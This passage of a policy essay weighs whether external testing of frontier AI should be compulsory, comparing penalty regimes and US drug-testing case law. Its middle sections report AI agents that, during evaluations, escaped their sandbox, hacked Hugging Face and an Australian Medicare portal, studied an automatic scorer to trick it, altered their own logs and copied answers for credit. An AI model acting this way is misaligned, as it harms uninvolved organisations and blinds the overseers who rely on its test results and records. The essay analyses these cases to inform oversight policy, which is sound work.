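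China's main sanction is controlling who may offer a service. Even after a provider has filed and launched, officials can order it to correct a breach of the rules and can suspend the service if it refuses. They can also have a foreign service blocked. Officials therefore don't need to prove in court that a provider deserves a large fine, because the provider loses its market while it waits for their decision. This arrangement also gives providers little protection against an official who objects to a chatbot's politics rather than its safety.

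| Regime | Financial penalty | Power over the model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Restriction, withdrawal or recall; interim ban in urgent cases | In force |
| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | None | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
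| Illinois SB 315 | Civil penalty | None that follows from a bad audit | Enacted; audits from 2028 |
| California panel | Left to legislation | Emergency shutdown, with judicial review | Recommendation |
| Australian plan | "Significant penalties"; possibly criminal ones | Undecided | Legislation due in 2027 |
| China's Interim Measures | Depends on which other law the provider has broken | No public launch without filing; suspension; blocking of foreign services | In force |

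### Example: when would a fine deter a developer?

The figures in this example are invented, except for the EU's 3% limit. Suppose a developer with a yearly revenue of $40 billion is thinking of launching a model without the tests that the law requires. The largest possible fine is 3% of $40 billion, or $1.2 billion. If the developer has a 20% chance of getting caught and paying the full amount, the expected cost is

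0.20 × $1.2 billion = $240 million.

Suppose a developer earns about $3.33 billion a month and faces a $1.2 billion fine for skipping the required tests. Suppose also that the chance of getting caught is low enough that the expected cost is less than about $333 million, a tenth of one month's revenue. If skipping the tests lets the developer launch a month before a competitor and brings in an extra $500 million of profit, it gains by breaking the law. A fine alone would deter it only if the chance of getting caught were above about 42% ($500 million divided by $1.2 billion).

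Now suppose the regulator can also take the model off the market. The developer earns $10 billion a year in the EU, a quarter of its revenue, and nearly all of that depends on this model. A six-month withdrawal would cost $5 billion in sales. Together with the fine, the developer would lose $6.2 billion, and at a 20% chance of getting caught, the expected cost rises to $1.24 billion. The breach would then be profitable only if the chance of getting caught were below about 8%.

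This calculation treats lost sales as lost profit. A developer without customers spends less on running the model, so it loses less than $5 billion, but it could lose more if the customers never come back.

A regulator may be less willing to withdraw a model than to impose a fine, because a withdrawal also hurts every hospital and business that uses the model. The calculation also assumes that it is equally willing to do either. If officials would withdraw the model in only 4% of cases and otherwise do nothing, the expected cost falls to $248 million, almost the same as with the fine alone. A regulator with several measures, including modest ones, may deter more than one with only a drastic measure it rarely uses.

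Openly refusing evaluators access is much easier to deter than submitting a thin test report that nobody checks. Unlike secretly skipped tests, a refusal is already known to the regulator, so the chance of getting caught is close to 100%. A fine alone could reach $1.2 billion. If the regulator blocked sales until the developer gave in, the developer would lose about $833 million in revenue each month, and the loss would exceed the maximum fine after about six weeks. A periodic penalty at the Digital Services Act's rate would add about $5.5 million a day, or $165 million in a 30-day month.

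The same developer earns $1 million about every 13 minutes, so a single California penalty would hardly affect its decision, though the bad publicity might. The penalties could add up if it broke the law many times.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City requires audits of some AI systems under its Local Law 144. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants have needed a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor. They must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day can count as a separate violation.

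*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster et al., 2024) describes how 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer with no report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell which explanation is true.

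The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department waited mainly for complaints, and it had received two in about two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline didn't reach the right department.

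Rejected applicants rarely know that a program was involved, so few had reason to complain, and a law that depends on complaints will catch few employers. Larger fines would not have solved this problem. Frontier AI laws should be easier to enforce in one respect, because they cover only a handful of famous companies and officials can visit all of them. But each developer calculates for itself how much computing power it used to train a model, and it writes the documents that officials read.

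### Audits of large platforms in the EU

The Digital Services Act makes it harder for companies to decide that they are exempt. The Commission publishes a list of the platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor says whether the company meets each duty and recommends changes. Within a month, the company must explain how it will make those changes or why it won't. The first large group of reports came out in late 2024, which suggests that companies are at least likely to produce an audit when they are named and given a clear deadline.

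The reports are long but of limited use. The law doesn't precisely define terms such as "diligent" and "effective", and auditors often relied on definitions supplied by the companies. Some auditors gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, the ones readers most wanted to know about. Auditors of frontier developers will have the same difficulty with vague promises in safety frameworks.

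The Commission's first fine under the act, against the social network X, did not result from an audit. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023, nearly a year before the first audits came out. It sent preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X €120 million in December 2025 over misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. If a similar case about an AI model also took two years, the developer would probably have replaced the model by the time the case ended, so interim measures could matter more than the final fine.

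### Foreign developers and downloadable models

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, but the European Commission explains that the EU's rules apply to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is established. A provider based elsewhere must appoint a representative in the EU whom officials can contact.

European officials can't easily enter an office in San Francisco or Shenzhen. According to Mondaq, the AI Office may inspect premises and interview people when it investigates AI systems under its direct supervision, but for general-purpose models the AI Act lets it request information and access. A company with large sales in Europe has good reason to comply anyway. A company with no staff, property or paying customers there could ignore a fine, which the Commission would need a foreign court to collect.

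Foreign governments may also object. Newsit notes that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions with the United States, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The Commission might be lenient for reasons unrelated to the quality of a developer's tests.

Enforcement is harder still for models with openly released weights. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that the EU's exemptions for open-source models don't apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer can't escape its duties for such a model just by giving it away. But the sanctions lose much of their force once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, because the developer can't recall or switch off the copies. The Commission could make the developer stop distributing the model and press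 websites in Europe to remove it, but people could go on sharing copies elsewhere. California's proposed shutdown power would have the same limit.

A regulator therefore has to act before the weights are public. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so the Commission should have some warning. It could then ask about the release plans, evaluate the model and, if it had enough evidence of a breach, use interim measures to stop the release. But the Act doesn't make the developer wait for the Commission to finish. If the developer publishes the weights first, a later evaluation can only inform people about a model they already have.

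## The argument for compulsion and the objections to it

Plenty of useful safety work is voluntary, so the usefulness of outside testing doesn't by itself justify forcing it on a company and fining the company if it refuses. The full argument for compulsion, put together from what lawmakers, researchers and some developers have said, has five premises:

1. Some AI models can seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk.
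2. Developers know more about these risks than the public does, and have reasons to understate them.
3. Voluntary testing is too little, because competition rewards speed and a developer can shut an evaluator out.
4. Outsiders find problems that insiders miss, or deter insiders from causing them.
5. Milder measures, such as publication, liability, insurance and rules on how people use AI, are not enough.

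Someone can accept some of these and reject others, and the law they should want depends on which ones they accept.

### Harm to people who never agreed to the risk

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards and no direct internet access on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI (2026) reported in its first public account and later updates that the agents found a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched program packages for them, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on other companies' services.

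Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government had agreed to take part in the test. An OpenAI agent had hacked the government's Medicare statistics portal in June while researching medical spending. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

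The harm so far has been modest, far below the 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the Medicare information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). These incidents show that models can harm strangers, but the claim that models could cause a catastrophe still depends on capability tests and on guesses about what similar agents might do to a hospital or a bank.

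The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the premise in a different way. In their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, they argue that whether a model is safe depends on who uses it and for what. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the link will lead to a shop or to malware. More thorough testing wouldn't help, because that information is outside the model. They therefore want most defenses against misuse to be outside the model too, for example in email scanners.

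The Hugging Face attack partly supports them, since the same models in a properly sealed environment would have harmed nobody. But the attack had no malicious user, and some of the danger seems to have come from training. Axios reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and sometimes received rewards for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the original, copied the answer and got full credit. A model that has learned to do this may also do it in other tasks.

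Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose outside testing either. They recommend that third parties with suitable incentives lead adversarial testing, and that this testing serve mainly as an early warning. Their argument is therefore a better reason to widen what evaluators examine than to keep evaluators out. Besides the model itself, evaluators should look at the tools it can use, the network it runs on and the people monitoring it.

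The 2026 incidents also complicate the case for compulsion because they happened during tests. A law that requires more hacking tests will give agents more chances to escape, and a small evaluator may be worse than OpenAI at containing them. Any such law should set containment rules for evaluators too.

### What OpenAI knew and when it told others

OpenAI had warnings roughly two months before it understood what its agents were doing. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents going online without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, and decided that the test could continue.

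The attack on Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face noticed and stopped it, then announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on July 21. According to OpenAI's talk at a security conference, the company learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

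For a week, the victim knew more about the attack than OpenAI did, even though OpenAI had all the records of what its agents did. This doesn't quite fit the premise that developers know more than the public.

The Medicare case fits much better. Emails and text messages released in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, show the following sequence in Australian time:

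| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | An OpenAI agent fails to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacks the Medicare portal |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally after reviewing past agent runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
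| September 11 | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the security flaw |
| September 19 | By about this date, the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute have heard |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

OpenAI therefore knew about the break-in for at least 29 days before it told the victim. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable. The government was also slow, and its security agencies had not detected the break-in.

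On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehavior by its models, along with six reports, none of which was about the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* says the framework puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track", which would explain the omission.

Security researchers often delay publication so that the victim can repair the flaw first, and nobody has shown that OpenAI meant to hide this one. The company has also published embarrassing facts that it would probably have left out if it were set on understating its problems. It admitted that its agents had read 956 secrets stored in its own systems, and that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

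But the usual reason for delaying publication is also a reason to tell the victim at once, which OpenAI didn't do. OpenAI also chose what to include in its account of the Hugging Face attack. Forlini points out that its 37-page report leaves out the prompt it gave the agents, while Hugging Face's shorter report includes code and evidence from its own systems. Developers also have reasons to say less. About two days before OpenAI's report came out, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. The premise holds in a weaker form. Developers sometimes don't know what has happened, but they hold nearly all the evidence and decide when anyone else sees it.

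### How developers have kept their promises

If developers reliably did what they promised, a legal duty would add little. Researchers have checked this in several ways.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises the companies made to the Biden administration, starting in 2023. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company had outsiders test its models by attacking them, and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

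These scores probably make the companies look worse than they are. A company got no credit for work it hadn't disclosed, and one that guards its model weights well has a good reason not to explain how. Apple signed only in July 2024, and some of the others barely develop models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include the leading American developers, each scored at least 60%. The study's clearest finding is that the White House created no way to check whether companies kept their promises.

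At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies went further, promising to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. They also promised to publish safety frameworks. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories.

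*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. These standards are very demanding for a young industry, and the grades apply to documents rather than to what companies do. But a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so existing practices could close much of the gap. Many frameworks say only that the company "may consider" an important step such as a pause, and several measure risk relative to competitors. If every developer accepts a little more risk because the others have, the whole industry can relax its standards without any company violating its own framework.

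Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, so its grades should be treated with some caution, but anyone can check this finding by comparing the old and new versions of a company's framework.

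### Competition, and why some developers ask for rules

Competition could explain this record even if every developer wanted to be careful. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to spend a month on outside testing before a launch. These profits, in millions of dollars, are invented:

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A: 100, B: 100 | A: 60, B: 130 |
| **A skips** | A: 130, B: 60 | A: 90, B: 90 |

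If developer B tests, developer A earns $130 million by skipping and $100 million by testing. If B skips, A earns $90 million by skipping and $60 million by testing. A earns more by skipping in both cases, as does B, so both skip and earn $90 million each. Both would prefer that they both test and earn $100 million each. A penalty of more than $30 million for skipping would lead both to test if it were certain to be imposed, because testing would then be the better choice for each developer whatever the other did.

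A developer can therefore sincerely ask for a rule that it wouldn't follow alone. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan and Republican congressman Jay Obernolte that would place outside evaluators inside frontier developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments can "confirm or build confidence in safety claims" and add independence and expertise. It qualifies this with "where appropriate", a judgment that a compulsory regime would no longer leave to developers.

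The Trump administration objects that the table leaves out a third developer, in China. If American law makes A and B test and nobody makes C test, A and B might both lose to C. The administration's stated aim is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which Hatheway quotes critically. In December 2025, the president signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and argued that 50 different sets of rules would be hardest on startups and that American companies must be free to innovate in order to win. The administration accepts testing but objects to making it compulsory. It has expanded the government's testing agreements and got the companies to sign the White House accord.

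How much a testing rule would slow American companies depends on what it covers. A rule that applied only to release might delay sales by 20 business days, but the developer could keep training its next model during that time. A rule that required outside approval at each stage of training would slow the research itself, and the administration's objection would be much stronger. Either rule would also bind foreign companies that sell in the United States. China's own requirement for release is mostly about forbidden content, so it does little to even out the burden of testing for dangerous skills.

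The objection is also stronger against a small country than a large one, because a developer could leave Australia and lose little of its revenue. Albanese nevertheless argued in November that Australia would benefit from AI only if the public accepted it, calling social licence "absolutely critical", according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Countries can also act together, and nearly 30 have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that an international framework will be very hard to create before the United States has a domestic one.

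### What outsiders have found, and what they have missed

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a good example of outsiders correcting a developer. In July, OpenAI said its agents had broken in to get the answers to the ExploitGym tasks. The investigators read the agents' reasoning and found a different motive. Within hours of finding each other on the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce an answer to any task. They expected the automatic scorer to detect that they hadn't solved the tasks legitimately, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to trick it. They also ran a large project to alter the logs of their actions.

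If agents steal answers, a developer such as OpenAI can respond by locking the answers away. But agents that study the scorer and rewrite their own records also put every other test result in doubt.

The investigation also had limits. Only three people worked on site, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from July 7 to July 13. The warnings OpenAI missed in May and June were therefore outside their scope, and the public learned of them from OpenAI's own report. METR has since asked for much more in future cases, including the ability to rerun the models and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It would also like developers to retrain models without parts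 of the data to see which parts caused the behavior.

Outside testing before the attack was less effective. METR and the UK AI Security Institute had both evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, but neither evaluation prevented the attack. The institute's results did give fair warning that such models could sustain long, complex hacking operations. The other model, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the hacking. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a range of outside testers. Axios reported on the index on July 7, the day before the main part of the attack began, by OpenAI's account.

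These cases suggest that outsiders help most when they have a specific question and the records to answer it. Writing about audits in general, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) separates how independent an assessment is from how specific it is, and notes that a very specific inquiry can be useful even with little independence. METR's two exercises against monitoring systems, at Anthropic and OpenAI, were narrow and found flaws within weeks.

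There is almost no direct evidence on whether outside testing deters AI developers from taking risks. The Gujarat experiment suggests it can, at least when the auditor's income doesn't depend on the company and officials act on the results.

### Immature tests and false assurance

Many people who like outside testing still think it is too early to require it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes efforts to check AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc. A law passed now could lock in poor methods for years. Singer and colleagues call the choice of when to act an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

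A legislature can avoid the worst effects of immature tests by not prescribing any test. It can require developers to admit qualified evaluators, give them adequate access and answer their questions, and leave the methods to people who can change them every few months. The immaturity of the tests is a strong reason not to let a score decide whether a model may be sold, but a weaker reason to keep evaluators out, since they can hardly improve their methods on models they can't examine.

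CDT also worries that, even with good tests, developers might do only the minimum if evaluation were compulsory. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues found that organizations tend to do this when they undergo an assessment only because a law requires it. Evaluators then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. A developer that once invited METR to look for problems might instead have its lawyers work out the least it must show.

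A minimal test can be worse than it looks if people take it for a thorough one. Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, that a thorough test catches 80% of the dangerous ones, and that a minimal test catches 30%. Suppose also that neither test ever fails a safe model. After a thorough test, the chance that a model that passed is dangerous is

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2%.

After the minimal test, it is

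(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7%.

Even the minimal test helps somewhat, because it lowers the chance from 10%. But a hospital that reads "independently evaluated" and assumes the model passed the thorough test will underestimate the risk by more than a factor of three. If the hospital then gives the model more freedom than it would have given an untested one, the test may have done more harm than good.

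Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, replies that voluntary tests can also be for show, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. She is right that a developer can choose an easy test without a law too. Whether a law helps depends on what it requires. Publishing the evaluator's methods with the result would help the hospital see which test was used, as would having a second evaluator repeat part of the work.

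Broadband Breakfast quotes CDT's Miranda Bogen, who used to lead work on responsible AI at Meta, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

### Publication, liability, insurance and rules on use

The last premise is the one that supporters of compulsion argue for least, although a government should normally try milder measures first.

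Publication is the mildest option. It has helped, since most of what outsiders know about the 2026 incidents comes from documents that companies chose to publish. But readers can't see the logs they would need to check a developer's claims. Vague published commitments are also hard to enforce. Stelling and colleagues found it hard to tell from the frameworks whether a company had kept its commitments, and they note that it is still unclear what would count as breaking one under California's law.

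Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, but lets the developer decide how to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better than regulation when companies understand their risks better than officials do, and when lawsuits cost less than a system of inspection. He argued that regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or would probably escape a lawsuit.

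Frontier AI has features of both. Developers do understand their models better than officials, which favors liability. But suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. The developer can't pay more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million.

The developer would refuse to spend $200 million on a precaution that removed the risk, although everyone else would gain far more than that. Victims may also never find out whose agent attacked them. Hugging Face found out only because OpenAI worked out that its agent was responsible and admitted it. For smaller harms that victims can trace, such as a stolen database, liability may well be enough.

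Insurance could fill part of the gap if the law required developers to carry it, because insurers would then want to inspect the systems they insure, which would amount to external evaluation. But insurers set prices from past losses, and frontier AI has very few. They would also cap what they pay, leaving the largest harms uncovered.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would support rules on use. A government could require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders, or banks to protect themselves better against automated attacks. Such rules work whichever model an attacker uses, including a downloaded one that no regulator can recall. They do little about a developer's own agents during a test. A better mild measure for those agents would be a legal standard for isolating test systems and a duty to tell victims within a few days. Either might have done more about the two OpenAI incidents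 than an outside evaluation of the models. A supporter of compulsion can reply that someone would still have to check that the isolation worked, and that OpenAI had believed its own did.

The milder measures are also cheaper, which matters because much of the cost of an evaluation is the same for a large developer as for a small one. If an evaluation cost $5 million, a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion would earn that in a little over an hour, while a startup with annual revenue of $20 million would need three months. Broadband Breakfast reports that a CDT paper warns of "regulatory moats", meaning rules that protect established companies from new competitors. Large developers' support for compulsory testing is consistent with that worry.

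A high threshold removes most of the problem. The Illinois audits apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a $5 million audit would cost any covered company at most 1% of its revenue. Thresholds based on computing power limit the burden less reliably. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and completes 500 trillion useful operations a second, training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $111 million, and a $5 million evaluation adds 4.5%. At the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, training costs about $11 million, and the same evaluation would add 45%. The EU lets providers test their own models, which spares small ones most of this cost. If the Commission starts to insist on outside evaluators, it will have to decide how to handle the cost to small providers.

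### Which duty each premise supports

The danger to strangers supports a duty to test and contain models before a developer's own staff start using them. The 2026 agents did their damage before launch, so a check at launch would have come too late. The same danger supports requiring approval before release mainly for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can undo their release.

Developers' control over the evidence is a reason for publication and quick incident reports. It is also a reason to let a public authority inspect the records directly whenever it chooses, because OpenAI took a week to find out what its agents had done. But it is no particular reason to delay a launch.

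Competitive pressure is a reason to impose the same duty on all large developers, with a penalty larger than the gain from not complying. That duty could be a yearly audit, as in Illinois, as long as the audit checks whether the tests took place. Competitive pressure is also a reason to give evaluators a right of access, so that a developer can't drop an evaluator for being strict.

Outside evaluators' findings so far support giving them records, staff interviews and a specific question to answer, either at regular intervals or after an incident. The findings don't support letting evaluators decide which models go on sale. Suppose two models in every 100 are dangerous, and an evaluation catches 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. It would block 1.6 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, or about six safe models for each dangerous one. That could still be worthwhile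 if a dangerous model might kill thousands of people and the safe ones were delayed by only a month, but not if the worst likely result were another break-in at a statistics portal.

The limits of liability and insurance matter most when the possible harm is larger than any company could pay for, which is also when the case for requiring approval before release is strongest. A legislature that wants to require approval therefore has to show that the harm it fears is this large and that the evaluators' judgment is reliable enough to justify stopping a launch, neither of which the five premises establish.

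## How institutions compel tests of their own members

For decades, employers, armies, schools and prisons have compelled people to take tests. American judges and philosophers have argued at length about when an institution may do this, mostly in disputes over drug tests and lie detectors.

### Who orders the test and what refusal costs

| Who must take the test | Who orders it | What the institution takes | What refusal can cost |
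|---|---|---|---|
| Train crews after a serious accident | The Federal Railroad Administration, through the railroad | Blood and urine | Nine months off safety-sensitive work |
| Customs employees seeking sensitive posts | The US Customs Service | Urine | The new post |
| Soldiers | Their commander | Urine | A court-martial |
| School athletes in Vernonia, Oregon | The school district | Urine | A place on the team |
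| Federal prisoners | Prison staff | Urine | Segregation and a later release date |
| Energy Department staff in sensitive posts | The department | Answers, and bodily reactions such as heart rate | Access to secret work |

LibreTexts' *The Warrant Requirement* reprints the opinions that describe the railroad and school rules. The railroad rules required tests after a death, a serious chemical leak or $500,000 of damage to railroad property. The company then had to take every crew member directly involved to an independent medical facility, which collected samples for a government laboratory. A worker who refused to be tested could ask for a hearing. In 1991 Congress extended compulsory testing, including random tests, to pilots, truck drivers and other transport workers.

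A commander can order a whole unit to give urine samples without suspecting anyone, much as he might inspect its rifles. An observer watches each soldier urinate. A soldier who refuses has disobeyed an order, and a positive result may be used as evidence at a court-martial. This practice had some influence on civilian testing. *Constitutionality of Federal Employee Drug Testing* (James, 1988) gives particular attention to the Army when tracing how public employers came to test their staff.

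Federal prisoners have even less choice. Staff also watch them give the sample, and a prisoner who hasn't produced one within two hours normally faces a disciplinary charge. Refusal is in the prison system's most serious category of offenses, along with killing and escape. The punishment can include up to a year in segregation and the loss of time earned for good conduct.

In Vernonia, pupils who wanted to play sports had to sign a consent form for drug testing, and so did their parents. The school tested every athlete at the start of the season and drew 10% of the names at random each week after that. Over a ten-week season, an athlete had about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of at least one random test. While pupils gave a sample, an adult stood 12 to 15 feet behind each boy, or outside the stall for girls. After two positive results in a row, the pupil had to choose between a six-week assistance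 program with weekly tests and suspension from sports for the rest of that season and the next. James Acton, a seventh grader, couldn't play football because he and his parents refused to sign.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reports that most American police departments use lie-detector tests to screen applicants, and that security agencies use them before granting clearances. An examiner asks questions while a polygraph records reactions such as heart rate. The examiner then judges from the charts whether the person was lying. An applicant who refuses the test will usually not get the job.

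### The "special needs" test

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable government searches. Officials normally need a warrant from a judge, based on good reason to believe the person has broken the law. Random drug tests can't meet that standard because they select people regardless of suspicion.

Railroad unions challenged the accident tests in court. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with them on two points. It held that a private railroad acts for the government when it tests its workers because the law compels it to, so the Constitution applies. It also held that taking and analyzing a person's blood, breath or urine is a search.

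The unions still lost, by seven votes to two. The Court applied an exception for "special needs, beyond the normal need for law enforcement". If officials have a purpose other than gathering evidence for a prosecution, and getting warrants would be impractical, judges weigh the intrusion on privacy against the public interest. They consider how much privacy a person in that position can expect, how the institution takes and uses the sample, how serious the danger is, and whether officials could deal with it by testing only people they suspect.

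The danger on the railroads was easy to show, because impaired workers had caused 45 accidents and incidents over eight years, killing 34 people. A driver who has been drinking may look sober until the crash, and alcohol then leaves the blood while investigators at a chaotic scene work out whom to suspect. The Court also expected the tests to deter drinking, since workers cannot predict when an accident will happen. It expected even negative results to help investigators, because they made faulty equipment or poor training a more likely cause.

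In weighing railroad workers' privacy, the Court thought they had long expected close regulation of their health and fitness. Medical staff collected the samples, and no one watched the workers urinate. The rules also left supervisors so little discretion that a judge asked for a warrant would have had almost nothing to check. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that the government was forcing entire crews to give blood and urine without evidence against any of them, and that people regret giving up basic rights in an emergency.

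The Customs Service had a much weaker case for testing in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab* (1989), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on the same day. The service required a negative drug test from employees seeking posts in which they would intercept drugs, carry guns or handle classified material. Its commissioner believed that the service was "largely drug-free", and of the 3,600 employees tested, no more than five (0.14%) had positive results.

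The Court upheld the tests for the first two groups by five votes to four. It reasoned that an officer who used drugs might take bribes from smugglers or misuse a gun, and that few positive results can mean that testing deters drug use. For example, airports had screened more than 9.5 billion people in 15 years and found 42,000 guns, about one for every 226,000 people, yet few would call the screening pointless. The Court sent the rule on classified material back to a lower court, because it seemed to cover baggage clerks and animal caretakers.

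Justice Antonin Scalia, who had voted for the railroad tests, called the customs tests an "immolation of privacy and human dignity". The government hadn't named any case in which drug use led a customs officer to take a bribe or shoot badly. Scalia also had the better argument about the numbers. Five positives in 3,600 could result from successful deterrence or from the absence of a drug problem, and the commissioner had said before the testing began that the agency didn't have one.

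Scalia then wrote the majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Vernonia School District v. Acton* (1995), which upheld random drug tests of school athletes by six votes to three. This time there was evidence of a problem, as teachers had seen a sharp rise in drug use and a lower court had found that athletes led the local drug culture. The Court added that schools act as guardians of children, that athletes already undress together and take medical exams, and that Vernonia didn't give the results to the police.

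The Actons had proposed testing only pupils whom teachers suspected of using drugs. The Court replied that the Constitution doesn't require the least intrusive search available, and that testing on suspicion might be worse, because a test would become an accusation and teachers might pick on troublesome pupils who didn't use drugs. In 2002, in a case from Tecumseh, Oklahoma, the Court approved a policy that required pupils to accept testing before joining any extracurricular activity, even though the argument about undressing in locker rooms hardly applies to activities such as choir.

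### Where the exception stops

Georgia required candidates for state offices, from governor to local judges, to certify that they had passed a drug test. A candidate who refused couldn't appear on the ballot. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law by eight votes to one in *Chandler v. Miller* (1997).

Georgia admitted that it had no evidence of drug use among its officials, and its test was badly designed for finding any. Candidates could choose any test date in the 30 days before they qualified for the ballot, so all but the most severely addicted could stop taking drugs for long enough to pass. Voters and reporters were also already watching candidates closely, unlike customs officers, whose supervisors couldn't watch them in the field. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Bars Drug Tests for Political Candidates* quoted Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's conclusion that the law reduced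 privacy "for a symbol's sake".

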